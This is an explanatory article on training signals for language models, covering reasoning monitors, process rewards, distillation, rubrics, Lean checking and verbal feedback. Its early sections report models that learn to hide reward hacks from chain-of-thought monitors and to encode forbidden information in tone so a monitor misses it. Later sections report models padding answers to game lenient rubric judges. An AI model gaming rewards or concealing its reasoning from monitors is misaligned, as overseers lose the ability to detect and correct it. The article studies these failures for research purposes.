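Developers read a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), or have another model read it, to find out how the model got its result. For example, the reasoning may show that a program passes every test because the model found the expected outputs and copied them.

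OpenAI's 2025 paper *CoT Monitoring* found that reading a model's reasoning could reveal reward hacking far better than watching only its actions and outputs. Penalizing models for reasoning that revealed a hack helped when done lightly, but under stronger pressure they learned to hide their intentions, as Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *The Most Forbidden Technique*. His rule is to train on what the model produces and never on the reasoning used to catch misbehaviour.

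Google later got similar evidence by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was applied to the model's written reasoning by mistake. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has the details, which Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes:

- Words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
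- Features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common.
- The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Anyone who looked only at the reasoning would have wrongly concluded that the problem was shrinking. As a rough estimate, if the number of hacks rose by the same 26% as the features, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end. The number that the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it did mention fell only from 89 to 80. Most of the 61% drop therefore probably came from the model describing its shortcuts in less incriminating words.

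In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without the reasoning, the frequency of such words stayed about the same, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. It doesn't show that the penalty caused the extra hacking, which may have increased because hacks earned reward. The run was also small and not part of any model that Google released, so larger runs could give different figures.

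The change can happen without the model planning to deceive anyone. Suppose an honest attempt earns an average reward of 0.4, a shortcut earns 1, and a shortcut the model mentions loses 0.7. The mentioned shortcut then earns 0.3, less than the honest attempt, but a silent one still earns 1. About one hack in nine was already silent when Google's run began, so training only had to make silent hacks more common.

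Dragan and Popa give the run as an example of why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning. One wrongly connected penalty is enough to break such a policy. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes similar accidents at Anthropic. It argues that these accidents may have hidden misbehaviour in current models or made deliberate misbehaviour look like a mistake. Later models could inherit the habit if developers use current models' reasoning to start training them. The post also notes that Anthropic's risk report relies little on reading the reasoning, which limits the damage to the report's conclusions.

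### Submitted steps and private reasoning

Process-based supervision and the rule against penalizing reasoning both concern the text a model writes on the way to a result, but they mostly don't conflict, because submitted steps and private reasoning serve different purposes. A submitted step is part of the model's work, so if a penalty on "72 × $0.50 = $34" makes the model write $36, the work has improved. Private reasoning is mainly useful to a supervisor as evidence about the work. If a penalty on "I'll just guess the profit" removes that sentence, the model may still guess, and the supervisor can no longer tell.

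The same distinction applies to actions. If a developer penalizes a program for containing copied test outputs, the penalty is the same whether or not the model's reasoning mentions the copying. But if the developer learns of the copying only from the reasoning, copying that the reasoning doesn't mention goes unpenalized. Lowering the reward for the attempt then has the same effect as penalizing the reasoning directly, even if the penalty is meant for the action.

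Scoring actions has the same problem, because a model can learn to get past any check that affects its reward. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a scanner that looks for malicious code in outgoing messages. A model trained against it might learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. The problem is milder, though, because when the reward depends only on actions, developers still have the reasoning as a separate source of evidence.

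Leaving text unpenalized doesn't guarantee that it is honest, either. In the loan task, a monitor penalized summaries that mentioned the applicant's nationality, and ordinary training led the model to convey it through a more favourable or more critical tone. At one point the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that it rewarded mentioning nationality, but the model still hid it in the tone. They think the model did this because it was already reluctant to mention nationality before training. The reward for the final decision was enough to produce the coded summaries, even without a penalty from the monitor.

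Some of the mathematics experiments fall between the two cases, because the solution that a PRM scores is also where the model does its thinking. This overlap matters little if supervisors only want to know whether the algebra is right, but it matters more if they also want to know why an agent sent an email or changed a file. DeepSeek's reward for keeping to one language also applied to private reasoning, but it was meant to make the reasoning readable and gave the model no direct reason to hide a shortcut.

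One way to combine the two ideas is to let the model reason privately before each step, score only the step it proposes, and give that step no credit for later rewards. MONA would remove the incentive to set up hacks over several steps, and supervisors could read the reasoning to catch hacks within a single step. Neither Farquhar and colleagues nor Heath tested this design. It would still put some indirect pressure on the reasoning, because approving a step also reinforces the thinking that led to it, including any thinking about how to impress the supervisor.

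## What do stronger teachers, rubrics and formal checkers add?

An overseer can reward only the steps she recognizes as good, and an answer key covers only the final answer. Developers can add outside information by having a stronger model score every token, writing a rubric of what a judge should look for, or using a program that checks each step of a proof.

### A second opinion on every token

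In on-policy distillation, the model in training (the student) writes an answer, and a second model (the teacher) calculates how likely it would have been to write each of the same tokens. The signal for a token is

ln(teacher's probability / student's probability)

with both probabilities based on the same text so far. Suppose the student has written "72 × $0.50 =" in the baker problem and is choosing between 34 and 36. For simplicity, we treat each number as one token.

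| Next token | Student | Teacher | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 0.6 | 0.1 | ln(0.1/0.6) = −1.79 |
| 36 | 0.4 | 0.9 | ln(0.9/0.4) = +0.81 |

Training uses the signal as the token's advantage, so 34 becomes less likely and 36 more likely. The student's average signal is 0.6 × (−1.79) + 0.4 × 0.81 = −0.75. Without the minus sign, this average is the reverse Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. It is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

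If the student does write 34, the rest of its answer gets almost no penalty, because $34 − $15 = $19 is correct subtraction and the teacher would probably write 19 next as well. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025) shows the same pattern in a real answer to a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student did the arithmetic but overlooked that ice melts. The teacher gave low probabilities to the words that began the wrong approach, but the wrong final answer got no penalty because it followed from the text before it.

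The signal needs no answer key, and it produces an update even when every rollout in a group is wrong. But the student gets a signal only for tokens it writes, so it must already give the right tokens some probability. Developers therefore usually start by training the student to imitate a teacher's finished answers.

Thinking Machines Lab cites these results from the technical report on Alibaba's Qwen3 models:

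| Training after the imitation stage | AIME 2024 | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | Not reported |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |

In its own replication, the lab started from an eight-billion-parameter student that scored 60% after imitating answers to 400,000 prompts. About 150 updates of on-policy distillation raised the score to 70%. The lab extrapolates that imitation alone would have needed two million prompts and 9 to 30 times as much computation to reach the same score, but nobody ran that training. The 30-fold figure includes the computation the teacher would use to write the example answers.

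These comparisons leave out the computation used to train the teacher. In another experiment, Thinking Machines Lab trained a model with 70 updates of reinforcement learning, then distilled the result into the original model in fewer than ten updates. The lab estimates that distillation used 50 to 100 times less computation. The lab's explanation is that reinforcement learning uses most of its computation to search for a good strategy, while distillation copies a strategy already found.

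### Merging specialists

By mid-2026, many developers were using on-policy distillation to combine models. Skills gained in one stage of reinforcement learning tend to fade during the next, so developers train a separate specialist for each domain and distil them all into one student. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using more than ten specialists as teachers, including ones for mathematics and programming trained with GRPO. Distillation replaced the mixed reinforcement learning stage that DeepSeek had used for its previous model.

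Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra also learned from more than ten specialist models. GLM-5's developers used an earlier version of the model as the teacher to recover skills lost in later training stages. Most of these teachers are the same size as the student, so they contribute specialized training rather than scale.

DeepSeek compares the teacher's and student's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, because it considers the signal from only the token the student wrote too noisy and often unstable. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) found that using only that token worked about as well as comparing up to 64 candidate tokens. The student in that study had only 1.5 billion parameters and one teacher, so the extra precision may matter more when a large model learns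 from many teachers.

### Why a stronger teacher can fail

Li and colleagues also found that a teacher's test score poorly predicts how much a student will learn. They used three related models: a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the same model after reinforcement learning had made it much stronger, and a 7-billion-parameter model that scored slightly higher still.

| Student | Teacher | Result |
|---|---|---|
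| Small model | Small model after reinforcement learning | Closed over 80% of the gap to the teacher |
| Small model | Seven-billion-parameter model | No improvement |
| Small model after reinforcement learning | Its own earlier version | Lost what reinforcement learning had added |
| Small model after reinforcement learning | Seven-billion-parameter model | Fell to about the same level |

The larger model came from the same training pipeline as the original small one. According to Li and colleagues, it therefore reasoned in much the same way, and the small model could learn little new from it despite its higher score. A student model copies its teacher's habits, including those that are worse than the student's own.

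Averaged over whole answers, the failed teacher's signal separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as the successful teacher's (0.75 and 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Li and colleagues suspect that the failed teacher's token signals pulled the student in conflicting directions and partly cancelled out, but they have not tested this.

Long answers cause a different problem, because the teacher has to judge text that it would not have written. When the teacher took over after 1,000 tokens of a student's answer, its accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's. After 16,000 tokens, the advantage was 2 points. Training worked best when answers were limited to 3,000 or 7,000 tokens. With a limit of 15,000, training became unstable near the end of the answers, and the instability spread from there towards the beginning. This is a serious limitation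 for agents, whose tasks can run to more than 100,000 tokens.

Distillation can also make later reinforcement learning harder. Reverse KL concentrates the student's probability on a few ways of answering, which leaves less variety to explore. In *Decoupling KL and Trajectories*, a 2026 comparison of distillation objectives, a student trained with reverse KL scored about 45% on MATH-500, then fell to 36% after GRPO. Forward KL averages over the teacher's choices instead of the student's, so it penalizes the student for giving low probability to anything the teacher might write. A student trained with forward KL started lower, at 40%, but rose to 45% after GRPO.

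Thinking Machines Lab calls the reverse-KL signal "unhackable" because a low divergence always means that the teacher would also have been likely to write the text. A PRM can give an empty answer the maximum score, but a student can reach zero divergence only by matching its teacher. This protects against reward hacking, but the student can still learn the teacher's mistakes. If the teacher also calculates 72 × $0.50 as $34, the student will learn to write 34.

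The method also requires a suitable teacher to exist already. For *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek first had to train specialists with reinforcement learning in each domain, so distillation passed on what they had learned from rewards.

### Turning a list of criteria into a reward

Where no better model exists, people may still be able to describe a good answer. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a model on medical and scientific questions using a separate rubric for each question. A language model acting as judge decides which criteria the answer meets, and the reward is

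total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

One of their questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severely acidic blood in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first because correcting the acidity too quickly is dangerous. The table applies the paper's rubric to two invented answers. Answer A does the calculation carefully and recommends the full 780. Answer B recommends 150 and gives the reason, all in two sentences.

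| Criterion | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 over four hours | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Shows the calculation | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Interprets the blood result | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Avoids the pitfall of ignoring overcorrection | 0.9 | No | Yes |
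| Reward | | 2.7/5.3 = 0.51 | 2.6/5.3 = 0.49 |

The dangerous answer gets the higher reward. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes this as a general weakness of adding up criteria, since a model can miss the key decision and recover the lost points by adding material nobody asked for. In its experiments, the appropriateness of answers collapsed during training. Shortening the answers by 42% did not restore it, and a judge from another model family ranked the models in the same order, so neither length nor the bias of a single judge explains the collapse.

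One remedy is to let some criteria override the rest. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to describe images faithfully, a confirmed pitfall cancels all credit from the positive criteria. Under that rule, A would get 0 and B would get 1.7/4.4, or 0.39.

A rubric reward carries more information than a good/bad label, but it isn't dense in the strict sense. *Dr.Credit* (2026) points out that GRPO still turns the reward into one advantage for the whole answer.

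### Rubrics against a single overall score

Gunjal and colleagues compared rubrics with a judge that rated each answer from 1 to 10. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model with each reward and tested it on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that doctors wrote rubrics for.

| What the judge had in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The question and answer only | 23.9% |
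| Also a reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

Rubrics raised the score by up to 12 points. The reference answer alone accounts for almost 8 of them, and turning it into a rubric added about 4 more.

In all three rubric rows, the judge read the rubric and then gave one overall rating. On the whole, this worked better than adding up fixed weights, which suggests that the rubric helps mainly by showing the judge what to look for. In a separate set of runs, removing each criterion's importance label also did no harm (38.8% without the labels, 37.2% with them).

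Rubrics can also supplement answer keys. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a study in which combining checked answers for closed problems with rubrics for open-ended ones worked better than using either alone. For tasks that are hard to check, DeepSeek has stopped using reward models that output only a number. In *DeepSeek-V4*, the policy itself grades answers using rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains it to grade as well as to answer.

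### How models exploit rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small model, to judge answers in both training and testing. Test scores can then rise because the policy has learned to produce answers that the judge wrongly accepts. Their improvement of up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, is less likely to have this problem.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem by training the same model with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as judge, and having three leading models check the results. At regular intervals, the study calculated the share of criteria the trained model had just begun to get credit for that all three checkers rejected.

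| Judge in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The weak judge accepted answers that met only half of a two-part criterion, or that mentioned the right topic without making the required claim. The strong judge made about a seventh as many errors, with nearly the same mix of error types. In medical training with the weak judge, performance on HealthBench peaked at update 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by update 450, while the training reward kept rising.

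Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no outside judges. They sampled answers with the rubric in the prompt, then calculated how much less likely the policy was to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria unprompted. With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 updates of the peak in the checkers' scores.

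A stronger judge doesn't correct a bad rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the three checkers preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but without it they preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4%. On a 7-point scale, they rated the trained model about 1 point higher for completeness, but 0.9 points lower for factual correctness and 2.9 points lower for conciseness.

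The likely cause is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something. Listing facts that an answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could be wrong or bloated. Mahmoud and colleagues haven't tested this explanation by changing the weights, and they ran each setting only once.

Some newer methods try to make individual criteria harder to cheat. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) has a program check any criterion with a definite target, such as a time or a position in an image, and leaves the rest to a judge. *MetaRubric* (2026) takes an answer, removes the evidence that a criterion requires, and checks whether the judge still gives credit.

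### Scoring qualities of the reasoning

Criteria can also describe the reasoning instead of the answer. Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *From &lt;Answer&gt; to &lt;Think&gt;*, score a whole chain of reasoning on three dimensions, so they don't have to divide it into steps:

- Confidence is based on the probabilities that the model gave its own tokens.
- Relevance measures whether the reasoning fits the question and any documents, and supports the answer.
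- Coherence is a text-quality score from a 70-billion-parameter reward model.

To test the scores, they chose the highest-scoring reasoning for each question and checked its final answer.

| Model | Random choice | Coherence alone | All three, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 67.2% | 78.6% | 78.6% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 63.5% | 76.4% | 76.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.9% | 85.5% | 85.7% |

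Nearly all the benefit came from the large reward model, and choosing by confidence alone was worse than choosing at random. The three dimensions may make a score easier to interpret, but they barely improved its accuracy here.

Wang, Su and colleagues then trained models to prefer the highest-scoring reasoning over the lowest, without using answer labels. Llama's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 8.8 points. The method did better than training on random pairs of correct and incorrect answers. Both methods used a fixed set of answers, so the result doesn't show whether the scores would stay reliable if a policy kept generating new answers to raise them.

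### How Lean can label a step

Proofs have no final answer to compare with a key, but a program can check them if someone writes them in a formal language. Lean is a proof assistant, which accepts a formal proof only if each step follows from what came before. Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, use it to label proofs in ordinary mathematical prose:

1. A language model writes a proof in numbered steps, pairing each sentence with a line or more of Lean. It gets no feedback from Lean, so its mistakes stay in the proof.
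2. Lean checks the formal steps in order. Steps before the first failure count as correct, and the failing step and everything after it count as incorrect.
3. A second model decides whether the failure is a mathematical error or only a fault in the Lean code. It may repair the code once.

This produced 10,634 proofs with about 152,000 labelled steps and no human annotation. The researchers then trained a four-billion-parameter model to label steps from the prose alone, and trained an identical model for the same number of updates on the human labels in PRM800K.

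| Test | Before training | Human labels | Lean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| New proofs from the same source | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| Hard2Verify | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 |
| PRMBench | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 |
| IMO-GradingBench | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 |
| ProcessBench | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 |

Part of the advantage may come from training on proofs, since PRM800K contains mostly short problems with final answers. The practical benefit was also smaller than the table suggests. When the Lean-trained verifier chose among 16 attempts at each olympiad problem, it picked a correct proof 35.9% of the time, versus 32.4% for a random choice.

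Lean's acceptances are more trustworthy than its rejections. In a blind audit of the data before final filtering, another model found an error in only 1 of 52 proofs labelled correct, but found none in 20 of 47 labelled incorrect. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues then removed every proof whose first failure seemed to lie in the formalization. The auditing model still rated 13 of 30 flagged steps as sound in the two largest classes of error they kept. If such labels were used as a reward, they would wrongly reject sound steps. Wrongful rejections did less damage than wrongful acceptances in experiments by Egashira and colleagues.

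### Why Lean and ProcessBench disagree

ProcessBench is the only test in the table where human labels worked better than Lean labels. Its annotators counted a missing justification as an error only if it made the solution invalid, while the Lean labels mark the first step that the proof fails to justify.

One proof in the data starts with 1,985 different numbers whose prime factors are all below 26. There are nine such primes, and each can appear an odd or even number of times, which gives 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns. The proof claims that any n of these numbers contain at least (n − 512)/2 separate pairs with matching patterns. This is true because, as long as more than 512 numbers remain, two of them must match and can form the next pair. But the formal version of the step failed, so the step got the label "incorrect", with an unjustified assumption as the reason. Of the four commercial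 models tested, two accepted the whole proof and two objected only at the next step.

A verifier trained on such labels should more often flag a step before the first error that annotators marked in ProcessBench. In a longer training run, the number of these early flags rose from 158 to 379, out of 3,400 solutions. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues think this difference in standards explains most of the gap, but they haven't checked whether the flagged steps are unjustified.

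### Contracts for each operation

Other tasks can have checkable steps too. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Bhat, 2026) builds a program from small operations, some of which use small language models. Each operation has a contract that its output must meet. For example, one contract requires text taken from a document to match the document word for word, and another requires a list of tasks to respect their dependencies.

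The contracts and declared types also help find a working program. If the last operation must output a call to a booking tool, the one before it must supply the tool's name and inputs. The method works backwards this way to determine what each operation must produce, so it doesn't need to estimate credit from many attempts.

On programming and customer-service tasks, models with about 30 billion parameters scored an average of 27.8 points higher with this method than with reinforcement learning at a matched budget. When Bhat replaced the guided search with random choices among programs that satisfied the same type rules, the median program's score fell from 65.6% to 17.5%.

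This is evidence for checking steps, but not for training a language model on dense rewards, because the main model's weights never change. A contract also detects only violations of the requirements it states. If it requires only that step 3 of the baker problem produce an amount in dollars, $34 passes.

### Checking the grader

A verifier trained on Lean's labels can read ordinary prose, but it is a learned model again and can find shortcuts of its own. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues designed its training reward to prevent the simplest ones. For a proof that contains an error, the reward is

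0.7 × (share of correct steps accepted) × (share of incorrect steps rejected) + 0.3 if the overall verdict is right

Suppose the last two of six steps are wrong. A verifier that rejects only the sixth scores 0.7 × 1 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.65. Accepting every step scores 0, and rejecting every step scores 0.3.

DeepSeekMath-V2 (November 2025) uses a learned grader to train a model that writes proofs, and it also checks the grader. A grader rewarded only for the right verdict could invent the errors it reports, much as the reward models that critiqued pairs of answers often chose correctly for invalid reasons.

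### Coverage, cost and resistance to exploitation

| Source | Tasks it covers | Main cost | Main weakness under training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's probabilities | Whatever a suitable model can already do | Training the teacher | The student copies its faults, and the signal fades in long answers |
| Rubric | Anything whose quality people can describe | Writing criteria and judging every answer | Lenient judges, and faults that the criteria omit |
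| Formal checker | Proofs and operations with exact specifications | Writing each step in a form that a program can check | Gaps between the formal version and what people meant |

Rubrics cover the most tasks and have the clearest record of being exploited. Formal checks are the hardest to fool but cover the fewest tasks, and they become easier to fool when a learned verifier replaces the checking program. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested their learned verifier only on finished proofs and suggest using it as a training reward in future work.

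A teacher gives the densest signal of the three, but the signal's reliability depends on how the teacher was trained. In a pipeline like DeepSeek's, a specialist teacher that has learned to pad its answers to satisfy a rubric would give padding a high probability, and distillation would then reward the student for padding, token by token.

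## Does feedback in words carry more than a good/bad label?

A judge that applies a rubric may write a paragraph about an answer before scoring it, but GRPO uses only the score. How much this discards depends on how predictable the score was. If an answer succeeds with probability p, a good/bad label carries on average

−p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p) bits

A good/bad label carries an average of 1 bit when half of the answers succeed and 0.81 bits when one in four does, as with the answers to the baker problem. A step label would also show where the $19 solution went wrong. The sentence "72 × $0.50 is $36" shows where the error is and gives the correct result.

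A numerical score is finer than a good/bad label, but it still recovers only part of what feedback in words carries. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one response that is redundant but correct and another that is compact but full of typos. Both might get 0.8, although they need different changes.

Longer feedback doesn't guarantee more information, though. "Please check your work carefully" adds nothing to "wrong". *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that self-criticism works poorly when the critic has the same blind spots as the model it criticizes. Self-criticism also can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. Even an accurate error message may not help if the model misidentifies the error's cause.

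### What the critic knows

*Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models use different kinds of feedback. A model gets up to five attempts at a task, and after each failure it sees its earlier attempts and feedback on them. For comparison, the model also makes five fresh attempts without seeing any earlier work.

One of the benchmarks, CLBench DKR, has tasks such as reviewing a podcast for ethical problems, and each answer is graded against a list of criteria. The table shows the share of initially failed criteria that the best later attempt met. The figures pool results from five models, each on 30 tasks.

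| What the model received | Failed criteria repaired |
|---|---|
| Nothing (fresh attempts) | 36.5% |
| Notice that the attempt had failed | 34.4% |
| Critique from a model without the rubric | 36.8% |
| Critique from a model with the rubric | 73.8% |

A critique written without the rubric helped no more than trying again, but the same models wrote useful critiques once they had the rubric. After critiquing their own work with it, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 each fixed more than three quarters of the failed criteria.

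Those two self-critiques contained direct instructions, while critiques written without the rubric contained leading questions, so the style of the feedback could also have mattered. But the other three models received questions whether or not the critic had the rubric, and their repair rates still rose from 31–44% without it to 70–75% with it. The critic's access to the rubric therefore mattered far more than whether the feedback was a sentence or a label. A critic with the rubric also reveals part of what the grader will check, so the gain partly measures how well models follow hints about the grading.

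In programming, a single bit can be worth a lot to a strong model. These are the success rates on HumanEval Pro, a set of Python tasks:

| Model | Five fresh attempts | Told only that the code failed | Shown up to two failed tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.8% | 61.7% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.0% | 33.3% | 89.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.2% | 37.5% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | 32.5% | 32.5% | 45.8% |

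Sonnet gained 26 points from the bare notice here and 17 on a second set of Python tasks. Yen and colleagues attribute these gains to Sonnet's ability to work out why its code failed. On CLBench DKR, the notice raised success by only 1 point on average, probably because a model can rarely infer an unstated criterion by reasoning alone.

One programming task shows the difference clearly, though the researchers left it out of these scores because its prompt was faulty. The tests called a function named "any_account_below_zero", but the prompt never gave that name, so a model given only a "failed" notice would have to guess it. The test details included the name, and Sonnet renamed its function and passed on the second attempt. Qwen3 Coder Flash got the same details and even remarked on a copy-paste error in the prompt, but it never changed the name in its code.

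Such failures are common. Claude Opus 5.5 labelled 842 revisions for the study. By its labels, 22% satisfied none of the requests in the feedback, 34% satisfied some and 44% satisfied all. Many revisions in the last group still failed, because fixing one fault made them fail a criterion that the previous attempt had met.

### Learning to do without the feedback

Most users want a good first answer, so training has to teach the model to avoid mistakes before anyone points them out. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests two ways of doing this. In the experiments, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model writes an answer, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model criticizes it, and the Llama model revises it. Rewarding both attempts with GRPO improves the revisions but usually does little for the first attempts.

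The first method trains the model to write its revised answer when it sees only the question. The update is

(r − b) · ∇ log π(revised answer | question)

where r is the reward of the revised answer and b is the average reward of the first attempts. The choice of b matters. Suppose two of eight first answers to the baker problem are right, and the critiques lead to eight right revisions. If b were the average of the revisions, every advantage would be 1 − 1 = 0, and the model would learn nothing from a perfect set of corrections. With the average of the first attempts, each revision gets 1 − 0.25 = +0.75.

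An unbiased update would also weight each revision by its probability without the critique divided by its probability with the critique. This weight is a product over all tokens, so if each token of a 200-token answer is 5% less likely without the critique, the weight is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. A few answers with unusually large weights can then dominate the update. Song and colleagues leave the weights out. This introduces some bias, but it worked better than keeping the weights, even when their size was limited.

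The second method trains the model to predict the critique. Alongside the usual reinforcement learning, it minimizes

−log π(critique | question, answer)

Every failed answer comes with a critique, so the model learns something even when every answer in a group fails. The paper's theory suggests that rare successes change the model's internal representations in only a few directions, while critiques can change them in more. But the analysis assumes a fixed set of answers and a simplified policy.

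The table gives accuracy on first attempts, without any feedback. The two MATH-500 rows come from training on different sets of problems.

| Test | Before training | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, both attempts | Matching revisions | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
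| MATH-500 (DAPO) | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| MATH-500 (DeepMath) | 37.6% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |

Both methods more than doubled GRPO's accuracy on the logic puzzle Knights and Knaves and on Shortest Path. On MATH-500, they scored 2 to 8 points higher than single-attempt GRPO. Song and colleagues found the largest gains where the training and test tasks were most alike. Binary Matrix is an exception to their general finding about GRPO, because simply rewarding both attempts raised first-attempt accuracy to 95.0%.

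Replacing each critique with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct made the method that learns from revisions do worse on both tasks tested, so the content of the critiques helped, not just the second attempt. But the critic had almost 30 times as many parameters as the learner, and the main comparison doesn't include a model trained directly on the critic's own solutions. It therefore can't show that critiques pass on the critic's knowledge better than those solutions would.

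Training a model to match revised answers also gives every token in a revised answer the same credit. Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO) instead uses feedback to score each token separately.

### Asking for an answer that would earn praise

Luo and colleagues do without a revised answer. They put the feedback before the answer and train the model to write the answer that received it. At first the model learns from praised and criticized answers alike. In use, the prompt asks for an answer that would get a positive comment. An ideal model trained this way would follow

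π(answer | question, comment) ∝ π_ref(answer | question) · P(comment | question, answer)

where π_ref is the model before training and P is the probability that the critic makes this comment. For example, suppose π_ref solves the baker problem 25% of the time, and the critic writes "correct and clear" about 80% of right answers and 4% of wrong ones. Asking for an answer that would get this comment raises the success rate to

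0.25 × 0.80 / (0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.04) = 0.87

In a second stage, the model writes answers conditioned on positive comments, a critic gives new feedback on those answers, and the model trains on the answers paired with that feedback. If an answer meant to earn praise gets a complaint, the model learns to associate that answer with the complaint.

With a seven-billion-parameter model and GPT-5-nano as the critic, this method averaged 38.7% on five mathematics benchmarks, while GRPO averaged 38.4% using scores from the same critic. On general reasoning, the method averaged 47.8%, and GRPO averaged 47.5% after a first stage of imitating correct answers. Differences this small may well be due to chance. The method's first stage alone averaged 28.8% in mathematics, slightly below the 30.4% from imitating only correct answers.

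The model learned what the comments meant. On MATH-500, it scored 68.5% when prompted for an answer that would earn full praise, and 17.1% when prompted for one that a critic would call incoherent. But when the positive comments included praise for concise answers, the model's answers became shorter and shorter and training became unstable, so the researchers removed comments about length.

The title of Luo and colleagues' paper refers to learning without scalar rewards, but their method still uses scores. They chose one correct and one incorrect answer to each training question and used the critic's scores to decide which comments were positive. Many of the comments were also general. A comment that calls the reasoning coherent and the conclusion correct contains little more information about a mathematics solution than a label does. This may be why Luo and colleagues matched GRPO, while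 Song and colleagues, whose critic could point out specific errors, did better.

### A correct critique may not help the learner

In *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback*, Singh, Sredharan and colleagues (2026) argue that a critique should be judged by whether the learner improves after reading it. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on Python problems so hard for it that 74% of GRPO groups gave no signal. Critiques from a fixed model helped only a little, so they trained the critic too, rewarding it when the learner's revised answer was correct.

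On MATH-500, ordinary reinforcement learning reached 36.6%. Adding the fixed critic gave 39.6%, and training the critic together with the learner gave 46.6%. The last two figures include a critique and a second attempt at test time, so they don't measure how well the learner does on its own.

The critic's reward depends only on the final answer, even if the critique is unsound. A critic that solves the problem and gives the answer gets the same reward as one that explains the mistake. That may be acceptable if the aim is a better answer, but a critique that only gives the answer is less useful to a person who wants to know what went wrong.

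### How judges guess right for bad reasons

A model that learns to judge answers can also reach the right verdict without a sound reason. A reward model that compares two answers usually gets its training reward for picking the one people preferred. In mathematics, a wrong method rarely produces the right number, but a judge choosing between two answers can guess correctly half the time. Suppose the judge has a sound reason in 60% of cases, always chooses correctly in those, and guesses in the rest. It is then right 80% of the time, and a quarter of its correct verdicts are guesses.

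A model judge can reach the correct verdict for the wrong reasons. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* compared judges' critiques with human ones and found that the critique was flawed in 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of a specialized seven-billion-parameter judge's. In one example, people preferred one account of the French Revolution because the other contained historical errors. The judge chose the same account, but it called both factually correct and based its choice on structure. A reward based only on the verdict reinforces this flawed critique because the verdict is correct.

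The researchers therefore gave the judge a bonus when its critique made the same main points as a human critique of the same answers:

- A wrong verdict gets 0.
- A right verdict gets 1.
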